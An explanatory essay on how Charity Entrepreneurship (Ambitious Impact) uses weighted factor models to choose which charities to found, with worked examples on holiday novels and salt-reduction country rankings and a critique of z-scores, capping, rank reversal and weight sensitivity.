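# Charity Entrepreneurship's weighted factor models for choosing which organization to found

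## Where the model enters the choice of a new charity

Charity Entrepreneurship is a London charity that helps people start other charities. In February 2024 it took a second trading name, Ambitious Impact (AIM), to reflect its growth from one programme to several, according to its annual report for the year to March 2025. The oldest programme, which keeps the old name, is the Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program. It provides founders with ideas, training, co-founders and money. Twice a year a group of would-be founders takes two months of online training, during which they choose an idea and a co-founder and write a proposal for a network of about thirty individual donors. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* (2026) reports seed funding of up to $200,000 and more than 50 charities launched so far.

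Founders usually apply to start a charity that AIM's researchers have already recommended. AIM picks the idea first because it believes that very few charities reach the top level of effectiveness, and its staff study those few in order to launch more like them. If that is right, much of what a new charity can achieve depends on which idea AIM picks, before the charity has any staff, budget or track record. There are hundreds of candidate ideas, and AIM's research department was down to three full-time employees in the year to March 2025.

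One tool for making the choice is the weighted factor model, a table in which researchers score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the products into one total. Ambitious Impact's guide for training researchers uses the example of someone choosing among three novels for a short holiday. The criteria are the book's Goodreads rating (30 per cent), how much the reader wants to read it (40 per cent), its reading time (15 per cent) and how heavy it is to carry (15 per cent). Because the criteria are measured in different units, such as stars and grams, the reader first converts each figure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of the three books.

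The options in the model are things a new charity might do, such as campaigning for a ban on leaded paint. A criterion can use a hard figure, like the number of people a disease affects, or a soft one, like a score for how feasible it would be to found a charity in India. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* gives three to twelve as the usual number of criteria.

### The 2019/2020 process

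Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* plans a year's work in hours. Researchers were to collect about 300 ideas in each of four areas (mental health and happiness, animal welfare, health and development policy, and family planning) and finish with one to four recommended charities per area. At each stage they would consider fewer ideas and spend more time on each, and at most stages they would assess an idea in more than one way.

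The weighted factor model was one of four methods. It added consistency because researchers asked the same questions about every idea. A cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates the good done per unit of money, is the most directly relevant to the incubator's goal, and it can reflect the difference when one idea could grow a thousand times larger than another. Expert views come from interviews. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View*, they are valuable because people who have watched many projects come and go can often tell where a new one will fail, and may know of unpublished studies. The last method, informed consideration, is the lead researcher's open-ended reading and judgement. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Informed Consideration* says this leaves room for points that no preset question would catch, such as when an intervention makes sense only if paired with another.

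In the first cut, researchers spent twenty minutes on each idea, five on each of four methods. Five minutes is too short for an expert interview, so they asked each expert about several ideas at once. For the weighted factor model, they intuitively rated each idea on four broad groups of criteria and added up the ratings. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* says the totals ranged from four to forty, which matches four equally weighted ratings from one to ten, so the model seems to have involved little real weighting at this stage. Researchers then averaged each idea's percentiles on the four methods, so the model counted for a quarter of the first cut.

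Twenty minutes is very little time to spend before discarding a possible charity. Charity Entrepreneurship defended this step by saying that every research team informally does the same whenever it looks into one area and not another. It also had some evidence from earlier years, when about half of its top charities came from ideas that looked very strong within the first hour of research. The other half turned out better or worse than expected. This gives only mixed support for a fast sort, because an idea that looks good only after a day's research may be discarded before then.

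At the next stage, researchers spent two hours on each surviving idea, using a single method that depended on the cause area. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas* explains that half an hour on each of the four methods would probably have added little to the first sort. Researchers used the weighted factor model only for animal charities at this stage. Experts on animals disagreed with one another and there was little hard data for a cost-effectiveness analysis, so a method that combines many partial sources seemed safer. It also allowed a comparison with the previous year's animal recommendations, which had relied mainly on a weighted model. For health policy, researchers used informed consideration because the ideas were too varied and complex for a rigid set of questions.

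The last stage was an 80-hour report on each of the leading ideas, with 20 hours for each method. Researchers began with 10 hours of broad reading, then spent 16 hours answering the model's questions, 10 talking to experts and 20 building a cost-effectiveness analysis, before returning to the model for 4 more. Ten hours of writing and reflection and ten of expert review completed the report. Most of the time planned for weighted factor models was for ideas that had already survived two cuts. The model's part of the long reports would take 800 hours, compared with about 100 for the five-minute scores across all four areas and 60 for the two-hour animal reports.

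Charity Entrepreneurship decided separately how much the finished model should count. The year before, the model had been the main method for comparing ideas, although the team sometimes also used unweighted factor models. For 2020, the team expected it to account for between a quarter and a half of the final judgement, still the largest share of any method, as the table shows.

| Method | Area that used it at the two-hour stage | Expected share of the final judgement |
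|---|---|---|
| Weighted factor model | Animal welfare | A quarter to a half |
| Cost-effectiveness analysis | Mental health and happiness | 20 to 33 per cent |
| Expert views | Family planning | A fifth to a third |
| Informed consideration | Health and development policy | A tenth to a fifth |

The figure for cost-effectiveness comes from Charity Entrepreneurship's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. These shares describe how much the team expected to trust each method, which could vary considerably with the idea and the cause. They are separate from the weights inside the model. The team also wrote down its prior view of an idea before the research and counted it as a fifth perspective, trusted less than any of the four methods.

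*Health and Development Policy* (2020) reports that Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 health policy round began with 256 ideas, drawn from conversations with experts and from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The twenty-minute sort left 31. After two hours of informed consideration on each, Charity Entrepreneurship chose seven for 80-hour reports (*Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020*, 2020) and ended up recommending two. In this round, the weighted factor model supplied a quarter of the score used to cut the list to 31 and was not used to choose the seven.

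Nonetheless, a weighted model would have columns for the reasons researchers gave at the two-hour stage. Lead paint regulation came first because the burden on health and income was large, GiveWell rated the idea highly, few people objected to it, and only 36 per cent of countries had any regulation. Universal salt iodization looked cheap and lasting, but too many organizations were already working on it. Voter information campaigns came last, after a researcher found a meta-analysis of seven randomized trials in which the campaigns had no effect on how people voted.

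### What researchers scored

For the longer versions of the model, Charity Entrepreneurship wrote out the questions in advance and sorted them into four groups.

The first group covers the strength of the idea, meaning whether there is a believable path from the charity's work to some good, and what supports each step. Researchers counted the randomized trials and other well-designed studies. They also asked "What do the experts think about the cost effectiveness of this intervention?" and "Does this intervention rely heavily on one type or piece of evidence?"

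Limiting factors cover what would stop the charity from growing and the size at which it would stop. They include money ("How high is the bar for funding?"), scarce skills, and the presence of other charities ("Are there any strong charities working in this area?").

Execution difficulty covers the problems of founding the organization and then running it well. It includes the questions "Have past projects in the area failed?" and "Will this area seem intimidating to founders?" Another set of questions is about feedback, such as how quickly a pilot could show whether the work was succeeding.

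Externalities are effects outside the charity's own results. Researchers asked "Could this intervention turn people off the cause area as a whole?" to identify possible harm, and "Is the field young or new?" to judge how much other charities might learn from the attempt. They also looked for side effects much larger than the direct benefit, including effects of human programmes on animals.

Evidence, cost-effectiveness and neglectedness are often treated as equals, but they sit at different levels in this scheme. Evidence and cost-effectiveness are both parts of the strength of the idea. Neglectedness, meaning how little of a problem other organizations already cover, is a limiting factor, listed under counterfactual replaceability (roughly, whether somebody else would do the work anyway). Cost-effectiveness also enters the process twice. Within the model, researchers were told to gather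 only existing estimates and not to build a new one, because their own analysis was a separate method with its own share of the judgement. Expert opinion enters twice in much the same way, so an idea that experts like can gain in both places, and the stated shares understate how much their opinion counts.

### Present practice

By the middle of the decade, the model played a smaller part. In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024*, researchers begin with 150 to 400 ideas, and two of them independently rate each idea in two to twelve minutes. They then spend 40 minutes on the evidence for each remaining idea, fifteen minutes on a weighted factor model, and half an hour on quantitative modelling. In the weighted factor model, each team member scores how likely the idea is to fail as a charity. Researchers use a second weighted model to compare countries during the deep research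 on the last five to ten ideas. The team decides what to recommend in a meeting, where it applies its targets in order of priority, starting with whether the idea clearly beats a cost-effectiveness bar and then considering the quality of the evidence.

In its training guide, Ambitious Impact describes ranking countries as one of its main uses of weighted factor models, and it uses a country example to teach researchers how to build one. Suppose a new charity wants governments to limit the salt in processed food. The researcher lists every country and scores each on factors like deaths and illness from heart disease, salt consumption and existing salt policies. The aim is to find ten or twenty promising places to look at more closely. The researcher then talks to people who know those places.

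For the choice between charity ideas, AIM's researchers finish their long reports and then summarize them in a spreadsheet that has criteria but no weights and no total. The columns change a little from one cause to another. For a recent decision on global health and development charities that deliver services directly, they were:

- the name of the intervention and a short description
- potential impact: the scale the charity could reach, the result of the cost-effectiveness analysis, and how speculative that analysis is
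- quality of evidence, split into evidence that a charity can bring the change about and evidence that the change then has the expected effect
- overall likelihood of success
- experts' views
- limiting factors: founders and key staff, access to information and to the people who matter, feedback loops, funding, scale of the problem, neglectedness, execution difficulty, and externalities and risks
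- remaining uncertainties and other notes

Nearly everything from the four older groups remains, but the arithmetic is gone, so the people at the meeting have to decide how much limited evidence should count against a large possible impact.

Ambitious Impact (AIM) recommends a plain table of this kind over a weighted model when the decision is important and the table is the only tool in use, when there are fewer options (15 rather than 100, for example), and when combining the inputs into one number would lose valuable information. AIM's own final choice clearly meets the second condition and probably the third, since a column on how speculative an estimate is would mean little once combined into a total. The requirement that the table be the only tool fits less well, because by that point the team also has interviews, evidence reviews and cost-effectiveness analyses.

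Ideas no longer have to come through this funnel. AIM's research site lists three routes to a recommendation: AIM's own research rounds, suggestions from trusted collaborators, and applications from people who bring their own idea. Every idea needs rigorous research, usually by AIM's team, and has to meet a high standard across the same criteria. The team can still accept an idea that is weak in some respects if the balance of benefits and drawbacks seems good enough.

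Charity Entrepreneurship still rejects nearly every idea it starts with, though the 2020 health policy round was slightly more selective, keeping two of 256. It reports that in the year to March 2025 it narrowed about 240 global health and development ideas to four recommendations, and about 130 ideas for farmed animals to three. Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) then recommended six ideas for the February 2026 cohort, drawn from research on climate projects with side benefits and on more conventional health and development work. It recommended four more for September 2026: taxes on sugary drinks, access to opioid pain relief, guided self-help for depression, and mobile contraceptive clinics. It expected to add about two others before the programme began.

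Pain relief had also been on the 2020 list, where it ranked eleventh of the 31 health policy ideas, so a low rank in one year evidently doesn't rule an idea out later. The researcher thought at the time that expanding an existing organization in the field might be better than starting a new one.

Some rounds are more open to outside ideas than others. For the September 2026 cohort, Ambitious Impact did not let people apply with their own global health and development ideas. For a special round on philanthropy, Charity Entrepreneurship invited applicants with or without an idea, but warned that the bar for their own ideas would be high.

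AIM has also become warier of treating all ideas alike, which was the model's original attraction. In a 2026 taxonomy of charity ideas, AIM says that using the same research template for every idea was one of the practices that had led it to poor decisions. The main doubt about deworming, for example, is whether the treatment works when a charity delivers it, whereas the main doubt about a ban on lead paint is whether a government will take the matter up. AIM (2026) has rebuilt the research process for its first animal-only round, due in February 2027. It will recommend "frontier problems" instead of fully worked-out solutions, and founders will have three months of funded exploration after the core programme. Researchers would struggle to score the cost or execution difficulty of a solution that the founders have not yet found.

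## From raw scores to a ranking

The salt example in Ambitious Impact's training guide comes from one of AIM's country rankings, in *Advocacy for salt intake reduction* (Fairless, 2024).

### Choosing what to count

Ambitious Impact considers choosing the criteria the hardest part of building a good model. A criterion should relate to how the charity would do good, which is why the salt model includes heart disease and salt intake. Fairless could have used consumption of processed food instead, but the figures on salt were more detailed and more directly relevant. There should also be data for most of the options, and the values should differ enough to separate them. A three-point score does little to separate countries if 90 per cent of them get a 2. The researcher should also be able to get the figures in a reasonable time. Fairless wanted a count of each country's salt policies and allowed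 two hours to build one from existing data.

Fairless ruled out countries where three or more organizations already worked on salt, countries too dangerous for most founders, and high-income countries. This is harsher than giving them a low score, because in a weighted total a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another. Where that is a problem, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service manual on methods of this type, suggests setting minimum levels as a partial solution.

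AIM's team disagreed about whether to include high-income countries. These countries cost more to work in, treat heart disease better, and are more likely to have salt rules already, but they also have older populations, enforce their laws better, and have passed more policies of this kind. Without them, the priority countries were Indonesia, Montenegro, Bulgaria, North Macedonia, Bosnia, Albania, Serbia, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Mauritius. The report's summary replaces the last five with Romania, Japan, Slovakia, Croatia and Hungary, so the decision to include high-income countries, made outside the scoring, changed half the list.

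For the remaining countries, Fairless used eight criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | A country scores better with |
|---|---|---|
| Years of healthy life lost to hypertensive heart disease, national total | 45% | more |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 5% | more |
| Sodium consumed per day | 20% | more |
| Salt policies already in place, out of four | 10% | fewer |
| National commitment to reduce salt | 5% | none |
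| Security | 5% | more |
| Range of groups consulted on major policies | 5% | a wider range |
| Enforcement of laws | 5% | more |

### Putting everything on one scale

Because the criteria have different units, the researcher converts each column to z-scores:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the country's own figure, and the standard deviation measures how widely all the countries' figures spread around their mean.

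Charity Entrepreneurship gives another reason for the conversion, which applies even when every criterion is already scored from 1 to 10. Suppose a researcher's scores for the scale of the problem vary a lot, but nearly every idea gets a four or five for tractability (how feasible the work is). Scale will largely determine the ranking, even if the researcher thinks tractability matters more. Converting to z-scores gives both sets of scores the same spread.

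When a lower value on a factor is better, the researcher reverses the sign of its score. For example, a country with many salt policies has less need for a new charity, so a high count should lower its total. Salt intake keeps its sign because a country that eats more salt has more to gain. Ambitious Impact's instructions omit the reversal step, although its worked example includes it.

India and China have so many people that they would top almost any ranking that counts people affected. But a charity in India may find it hard to work in more than a few states, and Ambitious Impact doubts that India would be several times better than Nigeria. It therefore often caps z-scores at −2 and 2, which ignores how far beyond the cap a country lies. With the cap, a criterion weighted at 45 per cent can add at most 0.90 to a country's total, while the other criteria together can add up to 1.10, so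 a very large country can still rank below a smaller one.

Logarithms deal with the same problem more gradually, by turning equal ratios into equal steps. Four imaginary countries with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million people would have population z-scores of −0.57, −0.55, −0.37 and 1.49, which barely separates the two smallest, although one is ten times the size of the other. Taking logarithms first changes the z-scores to −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Ambitious Impact suggests logarithms when a charity would deliver a service itself and might never reach the whole of a large country. For a national policy, where one law covers everyone, it may be right to skip the logarithms.

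Ambitious Impact mistakenly says that a country 100 times larger still gets a score 100 times greater after the conversion to z-scores. In the example above, the country of a billion scores 1.49 and the country of ten million scores −0.55. Tofallis (2011), in *A different approach to university rankings*, points out that z-scores do not preserve ratios. They do preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between values, so one very large country can still leave all the others with scores close together.

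Squeezing may explain why Montenegro, with roughly 600,000 people, ranks second for salt even though the model gives 45 per cent of the weight to a national total. If a few very large countries account for most of the spread in that column, the small and medium-sized countries all sit just below the average, and the criterion with the most weight hardly separates them. Salt intake can then determine the order. Montenegro's intake is 5,040 milligrams of sodium a day, against 4,143 in Indonesia and 3,497 in Bangladesh.

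Ambitious Impact tells researchers to enter 0 in empty cells after converting the scores to z-scores, since 0 is the average and should neither raise nor lower the country's total. A spreadsheet can then weight and add the scores with a single function.

### The three books

Ambitious Impact's example of the three holiday novels is small enough to check by hand. The reader slightly prefers a longer book, so a longer reading time raises a book's score, while heaviness lowers it. Each cell below gives the original figure, then the z-score.

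| Book | Goodreads rating (30%) | Appetite to read it, 1–5 (40%) | Reading time in minutes (15%) | Heaviness in grams (15%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *White Teeth* | 3.79 / 0.35 | 4 / 0.00 | 565 / 0.97 | 317 / −1.10 | 0.09 |
| *Foe* | 3.72 / −1.13 | 5 / 1.00 | 146 / −1.03 | 226 / 0.86 | 0.04 |
| *The Duke and I* | 3.81 / 0.78 | 3 / −1.00 | 373 / 0.06 | 255 / 0.24 | −0.12 |

The average reading time is 361 minutes and the standard deviation is 210, so *White Teeth* gets (565 − 361) / 210 = 0.97. Its total is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.00 + 0.15 × 0.97 − 0.15 × 1.10, or 0.09. With only three options, a z-score can't go beyond about 1.15 in either direction, so no cap is needed.

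*White Teeth* ranks first with a total of 0.09, which is 0.05 more than *Foe*'s 0.04. The Government Analysis Function explains that only differences between totals are meaningful on a scale whose zero is arbitrary, so these totals don't show that *White Teeth* is twice as good.

Ambitious Impact stops there. The recalculations in the next table are not in its guide, but they use its figures and its method.

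| Change | *White Teeth* | *Foe* | *The Duke and I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Remove *The Duke and I* | −0.07 | 0.07 | – |
| Move three percentage points of weight from rating to appetite | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Drop the rating and share out its weight in proportion | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.51 |
| Lose the rating of *Foe* and enter 0 | −0.23 | 0.38 | −0.14 |

*White Teeth* loses to *Foe* in all four cases.

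### Removing a loser

Removing *The Duke and I* from the list changes which book wins, even though it came last. The mean and the standard deviation are both calculated from the books on the list. *The Duke and I* had the lowest appetite score, so without it the appetite scores spread less widely and each point of appetite counts for more. One point of appetite counts as much as 0.06 of a Goodreads star with three books on the list, and 0.09 with two.

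Decision researchers call this rank reversal, meaning that adding or removing one option changes the order of some of the others. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 articles on it and traces the first demonstration to Belton and Gear in 1983. They found it in the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare options two at a time. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (Wang and Luo, 2009) shows that it also happens in simple additive weighting, the family of methods that includes the weighted factor model. University league tables have the same weakness. Tofallis describes an example in which removing one of four universities reverses the order of the other three.

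Not everyone regards this as a fault. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Saaty and Vargas replied to Belton and Gear that a new set of options may legitimately change the decision. This can be true when the options affect one another, as when a funder is choosing several projects to run side by side. It doesn't seem to apply to AIM's country rankings, since eating less salt would prevent the same number of deaths in Indonesia whether or not Mauritius is on the list.

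The risk of a reversal is greatest on short lists. Removing one country from a list of nearly 200 barely changes the averages, but a filter may remove dozens at once, and then it matters whether the researcher calculates the z-scores before or after filtering. In the salt report, the five countries on both lists are in the same order, so there is no sign of a reversal among them.

Scales that don't depend on the options remove the problem. Suppose the reader uses scales of 1 to 5 for ratings and appetite, 0 to 600 minutes for reading time, and 500 grams down to 0 for heaviness, and converts each figure to a fraction of its range. *Foe* then gets 0.72, *White Teeth* 0.71 and *The Duke and I* 0.58, and removing any book doesn't change the other totals. But the reader still has to choose where each scale begins and ends. If the reading scale starts at two hours instead of zero, *White Teeth*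 moves back ahead of *Foe* by less than 0.01.

### Small changes in the weights

*White Teeth* wins only because of the exact weights chosen. *Foe* would come first if slightly more than two percentage points moved from rating to appetite, or if two moved from reading time to heaviness. Few readers could explain why appetite deserves 40 per cent and not 43. In the salt ranking, every weight is a multiple of five, so a shift of two or three points is within the rounding.

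Trying several sets of weights shows which parts of a ranking hold up. *The Duke and I* takes first place from *White Teeth* only when about 15 points of weight move from appetite to rating, so the reader can be fairly confident in leaving *The Duke and I* at home. The other two books are too close to call. The Government Analysis Function recommends changing uncertain inputs one at a time, to their highest and lowest plausible values, and then in combination. A researcher who did this for countries could report which ones stay near the top throughout, which would be more useful than an exact order.

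### Criteria that barely vary

The three Goodreads ratings run from 3.72 to 3.81, a gap few readers would notice. The reading times run from about two and a half hours to more than nine. After the conversion, the gap between lowest and highest is almost the same in both columns, at 1.9 standard deviations for the ratings and 2.0 for the times. The rating also has twice the weight, so an extra hundredth of a star makes up for almost 90 more minutes of reading.

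Charity Entrepreneurship's argument for z-scores holds if a researcher gives every idea a four or five for tractability out of habit, because stretching the scores then recovers real differences. But if the ideas really are about equally tractable, stretching the scores exaggerates trivial differences. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the ideas can tell them apart. The three-point score on which 90 per cent of countries get a 2 is an extreme case. If the rest divide evenly between 1 and 3, each country with a 3 has a z-score of about 3.2, and even after the cap it gets the largest bonus the criterion can give.

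The choice of conversion can therefore matter as much as the weights. Tofallis reports a test by Yorke and Longden on the *Sunday Times* league table of 119 British institutions for 2004. The newspaper had divided each figure by the highest in its column. When Yorke and Longden used z-scores on the same data, 21 institutions moved by more than ten places.

For the books, the simplest remedy is to drop the rating, and *Foe* then wins by a wide margin. A less drastic remedy is to look at the data before setting the weights. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights based only on a criterion's name, because a criterion like safety sounds important even when the options hardly differ on it. It recommends swing weighting, in which people compare how much it matters to go from worst to best on each criterion. The reader would ask whether going from 3.72 to 3.81 stars matters three-quarters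 as much as going from an appetite of 3 to 5. The weights of 30 and 40 per cent imply roughly that, but hardly anyone would agree.

### Missing figures and overlapping criteria

Entering 0 for a missing figure can change how the other options rank. *Foe* has the worst rating of the three books. If that rating were missing, *Foe* would count as average on quality, and the mean and standard deviation would come from the other two books. *White Teeth* would then be the worse of the two rated books and would fall from first place to last.

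Data on countries may not be missing at random, since a government that enforces few laws may also collect few statistics. Such a country would get an average score on any factor nobody had measured there. A researcher can mark the empty cells, show how much of each total depends on them, and recalculate with plausible low and high figures. If a country keeps its place only with the high figure, the researcher should look for the actual figure before relying on the ranking.

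Overlapping criteria can also distort a ranking by counting the same merit twice. In the salt ranking, total disease burden and burden per 100,000 people come from the same disease data and together carry half the weight. The number of salt policies and the national commitment both measure neglectedness, though Fairless was unsure what the commitment was worth, since it may be vague. A country with neither scores higher on both measures, even though both may reflect one fact about its government. Overlapping criteria can still be useful, since a small country can have a high rate of heart disease but a low total. But the researcher should first decide how much neglectedness should count in total, then divide that weight between the two measures or merge them.

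Overlapping criteria can also cancel each other out. Longer books are usually heavier, and in the holiday example length is an advantage but heaviness is a drawback. *White Teeth* gains 0.15 for reading time and loses 0.16 for heaviness, while *Foe* loses 0.15 and gains 0.13. The two criteria carry 30 per cent of the stated weight, but together they move no book's total by more than 0.05.

Adding up the scores also assumes that the trade-off between two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. The Government Analysis Function's manual treats the answer "it depends", when people compare two criteria, as a practical sign that this is false. A reader might well give that answer about reading time, since a long book is an advantage only to someone who wants to read it. The manual advises revising the criteria until the answer no longer depends on anything else. The reader could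 replace appetite and reading time with a single estimate of how many hours of the holiday they would enjoy spending on each book.

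## How far the ranking can be trusted

### Adding and multiplying

Researchers add up weighted scores in a weighted factor model, but in a cost-effectiveness analysis they mostly multiply and divide, so a tenfold error in any number they multiply or divide by changes the result tenfold. Suppose a charity has $500,000 to reach 100,000 people. It expects 5 per cent of them to change their behaviour, and each of those to gain a fifth of a year of healthy life. That makes 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,000 healthy years, at $500 each. If only 0.5 per cent change their behaviour, each healthy year costs $5,000.

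AIM caps z-scores at 2 in either direction, so a criterion can raise or lower the weighted total by at most twice its weight, or 0.20 for a weight of 10 per cent, however wrong the figure is. Charity Entrepreneurship calls this "sandboxing" and counts it among the model's strengths. Its example is an intervention that would affect a huge number of beings but has very little chance of working. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, that huge number can make all the other figures trivial.

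The cap provides this protection, though, not the adding. Without a cap, a z-score among n options can be as high as (n − 1)/√n. For 200 countries that is about 14, so a criterion with a weight of 10 per cent could add 1.4 to one country's total.

Adding and multiplying are also closer than they look, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(people × effect / cost) = log(people) + log(effect) − log(cost)

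Adding the logarithms of these three figures with equal weights, without z-scores or a cap, would give exactly the same ranking as a cost-effectiveness analysis. In practice, the methods differ because the weighted model caps each criterion and uses weights that somebody chose.

### An inflated guess and a real advantage

The limit is useful when a figure is badly wrong. Charity Entrepreneurship cites a published estimate for deworming in which GiveWell found five errors. Together they helped make the treatment look a hundred times more cost-effective than it was. Small errors can have this effect, since five that each inflate an estimate 2.5 times will together inflate it almost a hundred times. If cost-effectiveness were one criterion with a weight of 25 per cent, and deworming deserved an average score on it, the same overestimate could add no more than 0.50 to its total.

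An idea with a very high estimate is more likely than others to contain errors in its favour, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Charity Entrepreneurship assumed that very high results from its five-minute cost-effectiveness analyses were almost certainly mistakes, and used percentiles instead of the raw results. Weighted totals have the same problem, but one bad figure distorts them less than it would a cost-effectiveness estimate.

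An outlier can still distort a ranking that uses z-scores. *Your tools aren't perfect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, ranks three imaginary malaria charities. Cost-effectiveness carries 60 per cent of the weight, and evidence and potential scale carry 20 per cent each. The post then adds a fourth charity, which plans to end malaria by politely asking mosquitoes to stop and projects one life saved for every $10. With z-scores, the fourth charity doesn't win. But its projections are so extreme that the other three get nearly identical scores for cost-effectiveness and scale. Their order then depends on evidence, and the charity that had been last comes first. AIM's cap would not prevent this rank reversal, because with four options no z-score can go above 1.5.

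When a very high figure is correct, the limit becomes a drawback. Imagine that idea A does ten times as much good per dollar as idea B, but has weaker evidence behind it and would be harder to carry out:

| Idea | Cost-effectiveness (40%) | Evidence (30%) | Ease of execution (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 (capped) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

B ranks above A, and would still do so if A were a thousand times better. Whether it should depends on how likely the estimate that A does ten times as much good as B is to be right. Suppose that chance is one in five, A otherwise achieves nothing, and B's estimate is sound. A would then do twice as much good as B on average. Under these assumptions, B is the better choice only if the chance is below one in ten, but researchers have no place in the table to enter that chance.

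Charity Entrepreneurship accepted that using percentiles might undervalue remarkably cost-effective ideas, but believed such ideas should also do well on other measures. That seems doubtful for a new field, where an excellent idea that nobody has tried would probably have thin evidence and uncertain execution.

A weighted factor model can rank an idea first even when its side effects do more harm than its direct work does good. If externalities have a weight of 10 per cent, the worst possible score on them lowers an idea's total by only 0.20 points, even if the side effects do five times as much harm as the direct work does good. Charity Entrepreneurship's preset questions include whether an idea has "huge flow-through effects that could dwarf the direct effects". One of its examples is the "meat eater problem": people whose lives a charity saves, or whose incomes it raises, may eat more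 meat, so more animals suffer on farms. A researcher who answers yes to this question has a reason to stop scoring the idea.

### Thresholds and vetoes

One remedy is to handle such matters outside the weighted sum. Researchers can set a threshold and drop any option that scores below it on a given criterion. *Your tools aren't perfect* suggests ignoring any charity that scores less than 5 out of 10 for evidence, and Fairless's filters for dangerous and crowded countries worked in the same way. Researchers can also use a veto, a finding that rules an option out whatever its other scores. A veto suits the side effects above. The team would first decide whether the harm could plausibly outweigh the benefit, and would rank the idea only if it could not.

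Another remedy is to multiply the scores. *Weighted factor models*, a forum post by a former user of these models at AIM, recommends the weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the post's example, a charity is choosing where to treat an imaginary disease. With an ordinary weighted average, the winner is a country with no cases at all, which scores 7.00 out of 10 because it has few diagnostic tools, no competing charities and an easy legal climate. With the geometric mean, that country scores zero, and the country with the most cases moves from third place to first, with 6.53.

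Researchers can't use this method with AIM's z-scores because about half of them are negative. A commenter from CEARCH, which also ranks countries, said they use geometric means there but warned that these are more sensitive to errors in single figures, and preferred adding scores when the data are poor. So the choice again depends on whether a very low score is more likely to be accurate or mistaken.

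Thresholds have the same difficulty, because an idea just below one is rejected while an idea just above it loses nothing. The risk of rejecting a good idea grows with the number of thresholds. A good idea with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of eight independent thresholds passes all eight only 43 per cent of the time. A commenter on *Multi-factor decision making math*, a post proposing pass-or-fail factors, objected that such factors are a good way "to robustly get to mediocrity", because they select projects with no red flags and nothing outstanding.

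No threshold would rescue idea A, either. A team would need a different kind of rule, such as looking more closely at any idea whose estimated cost-effectiveness is several times that of the others, whatever its total score. AIM now checks ideas against a cost-effectiveness bar first. This partly addresses the problem, because good scores elsewhere can't make up for poor cost-effectiveness.

### Five hours or fifty

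AIM's co-founder Joey Savoie has defended the weighted factor model mainly as a tool for quick work. In *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model* (2024), Savoie and Ben Williamson recommend using it for many decisions. A reader commented that they thought cost-effectiveness analyses would be better than weighted models if they covered the same options and variables, and pointed to GiveWell, which compares the most promising countries by cost-effectiveness.

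Savoie answered that a weighted factor model was more useful "every time" when less than five hours were available, but that at fifty hours the answer was "a lot less clear". He reasoned that cost-effectiveness analyses contain more errors and that those errors distort the result more. He also thought it misleading to describe GiveWell as focused on cost-effectiveness, because it has four criteria and leaves two of them out of its explicit calculations. The reader replied with statements from GiveWell's staff. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, had said that cost-effectiveness estimates made up more than 80 per cent of the case for funding malaria and deworming programmes. Another staff member had called the estimate "nearly always the most important factor", though not the only one.

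They agreed that cost-effectiveness analysis improves relative to the weighted model as researchers put in more time. They did not settle how much time it needs to become the better method, and neither proposed a test. AIM's experience with five-minute estimates, which could vary by orders of magnitude, supports Savoie's view of very short work. But the long reports of 2020 allowed 20 hours for each method, which is between Savoie's two figures, so the exchange does not settle which method is better for them. In AIM's more recent process, researchers use both methods on the same idea rather than choosing between them.

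The post also gives personal estimates, rather than evidence, that the odds of picking the best option are about 66 per cent with a good procedure and 20 per cent with a typical one. The estimates concern a broader routine in which someone thinks of at least three angles and three quite different solutions, then compares the top three options on at least nine pros and cons. Most of the benefit may come from having more options to choose from.

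### The flaws AIM lists

Charity Entrepreneurship published a list of the model's flaws, starting with the most important. The first is that few others use such models so formally, which "suggests there might be an unknown but good reason" for avoiding them. The second is that the model is inflexible. Its questions and weights are fixed in advance, so a factor that usually matters can count heavily against an idea for which it hardly matters, and researchers spend hours on questions that don't apply.

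It replied that fixed questions also reduce bias because they leave less to interpret, so researchers with different starting intuitions should reach the same conclusion more often. That is a reasonable expectation, but if a question is badly chosen, researchers can agree and still be wrong.

The model also takes a lot of time to design before any research appears, and the team learns slowly whether the design works. Charity Entrepreneurship gave no specific answer to this problem. It worried too that numbers make subjective judgements look objective, and recommended explaining clearly where the numbers come from.

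The last flaw is that readers may struggle to trace the reasons for a weight. This can be true even though, as Charity Entrepreneurship claims, people can easily see which factors produced a result. A reader can see at once that execution difficulty lowered an idea's ranking, but not why that column has its weight or which of some twenty questions decided the score. Charity Entrepreneurship's general response to all these flaws was to use the model alongside three other methods.

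Some weaknesses in a weighted factor model are easier to check for than to remove. A member of the survey team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, writes in *Some things you might want to do* that people who build these models often skip the techniques that would test their robustness. The team had advised one project whose staff were confused by how their own model behaved.

### Testing the model against AIM's own conclusions

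Charity Entrepreneurship planned to test how well each criterion predicts its final decisions. The model keeps each criterion in a separate column, so researchers could correlate every column with those decisions. They could learn, for example, whether the evidence score predicts which ideas they recommend after a long report, and then use the best predictors to discard ideas faster. The account of the plan includes no results.

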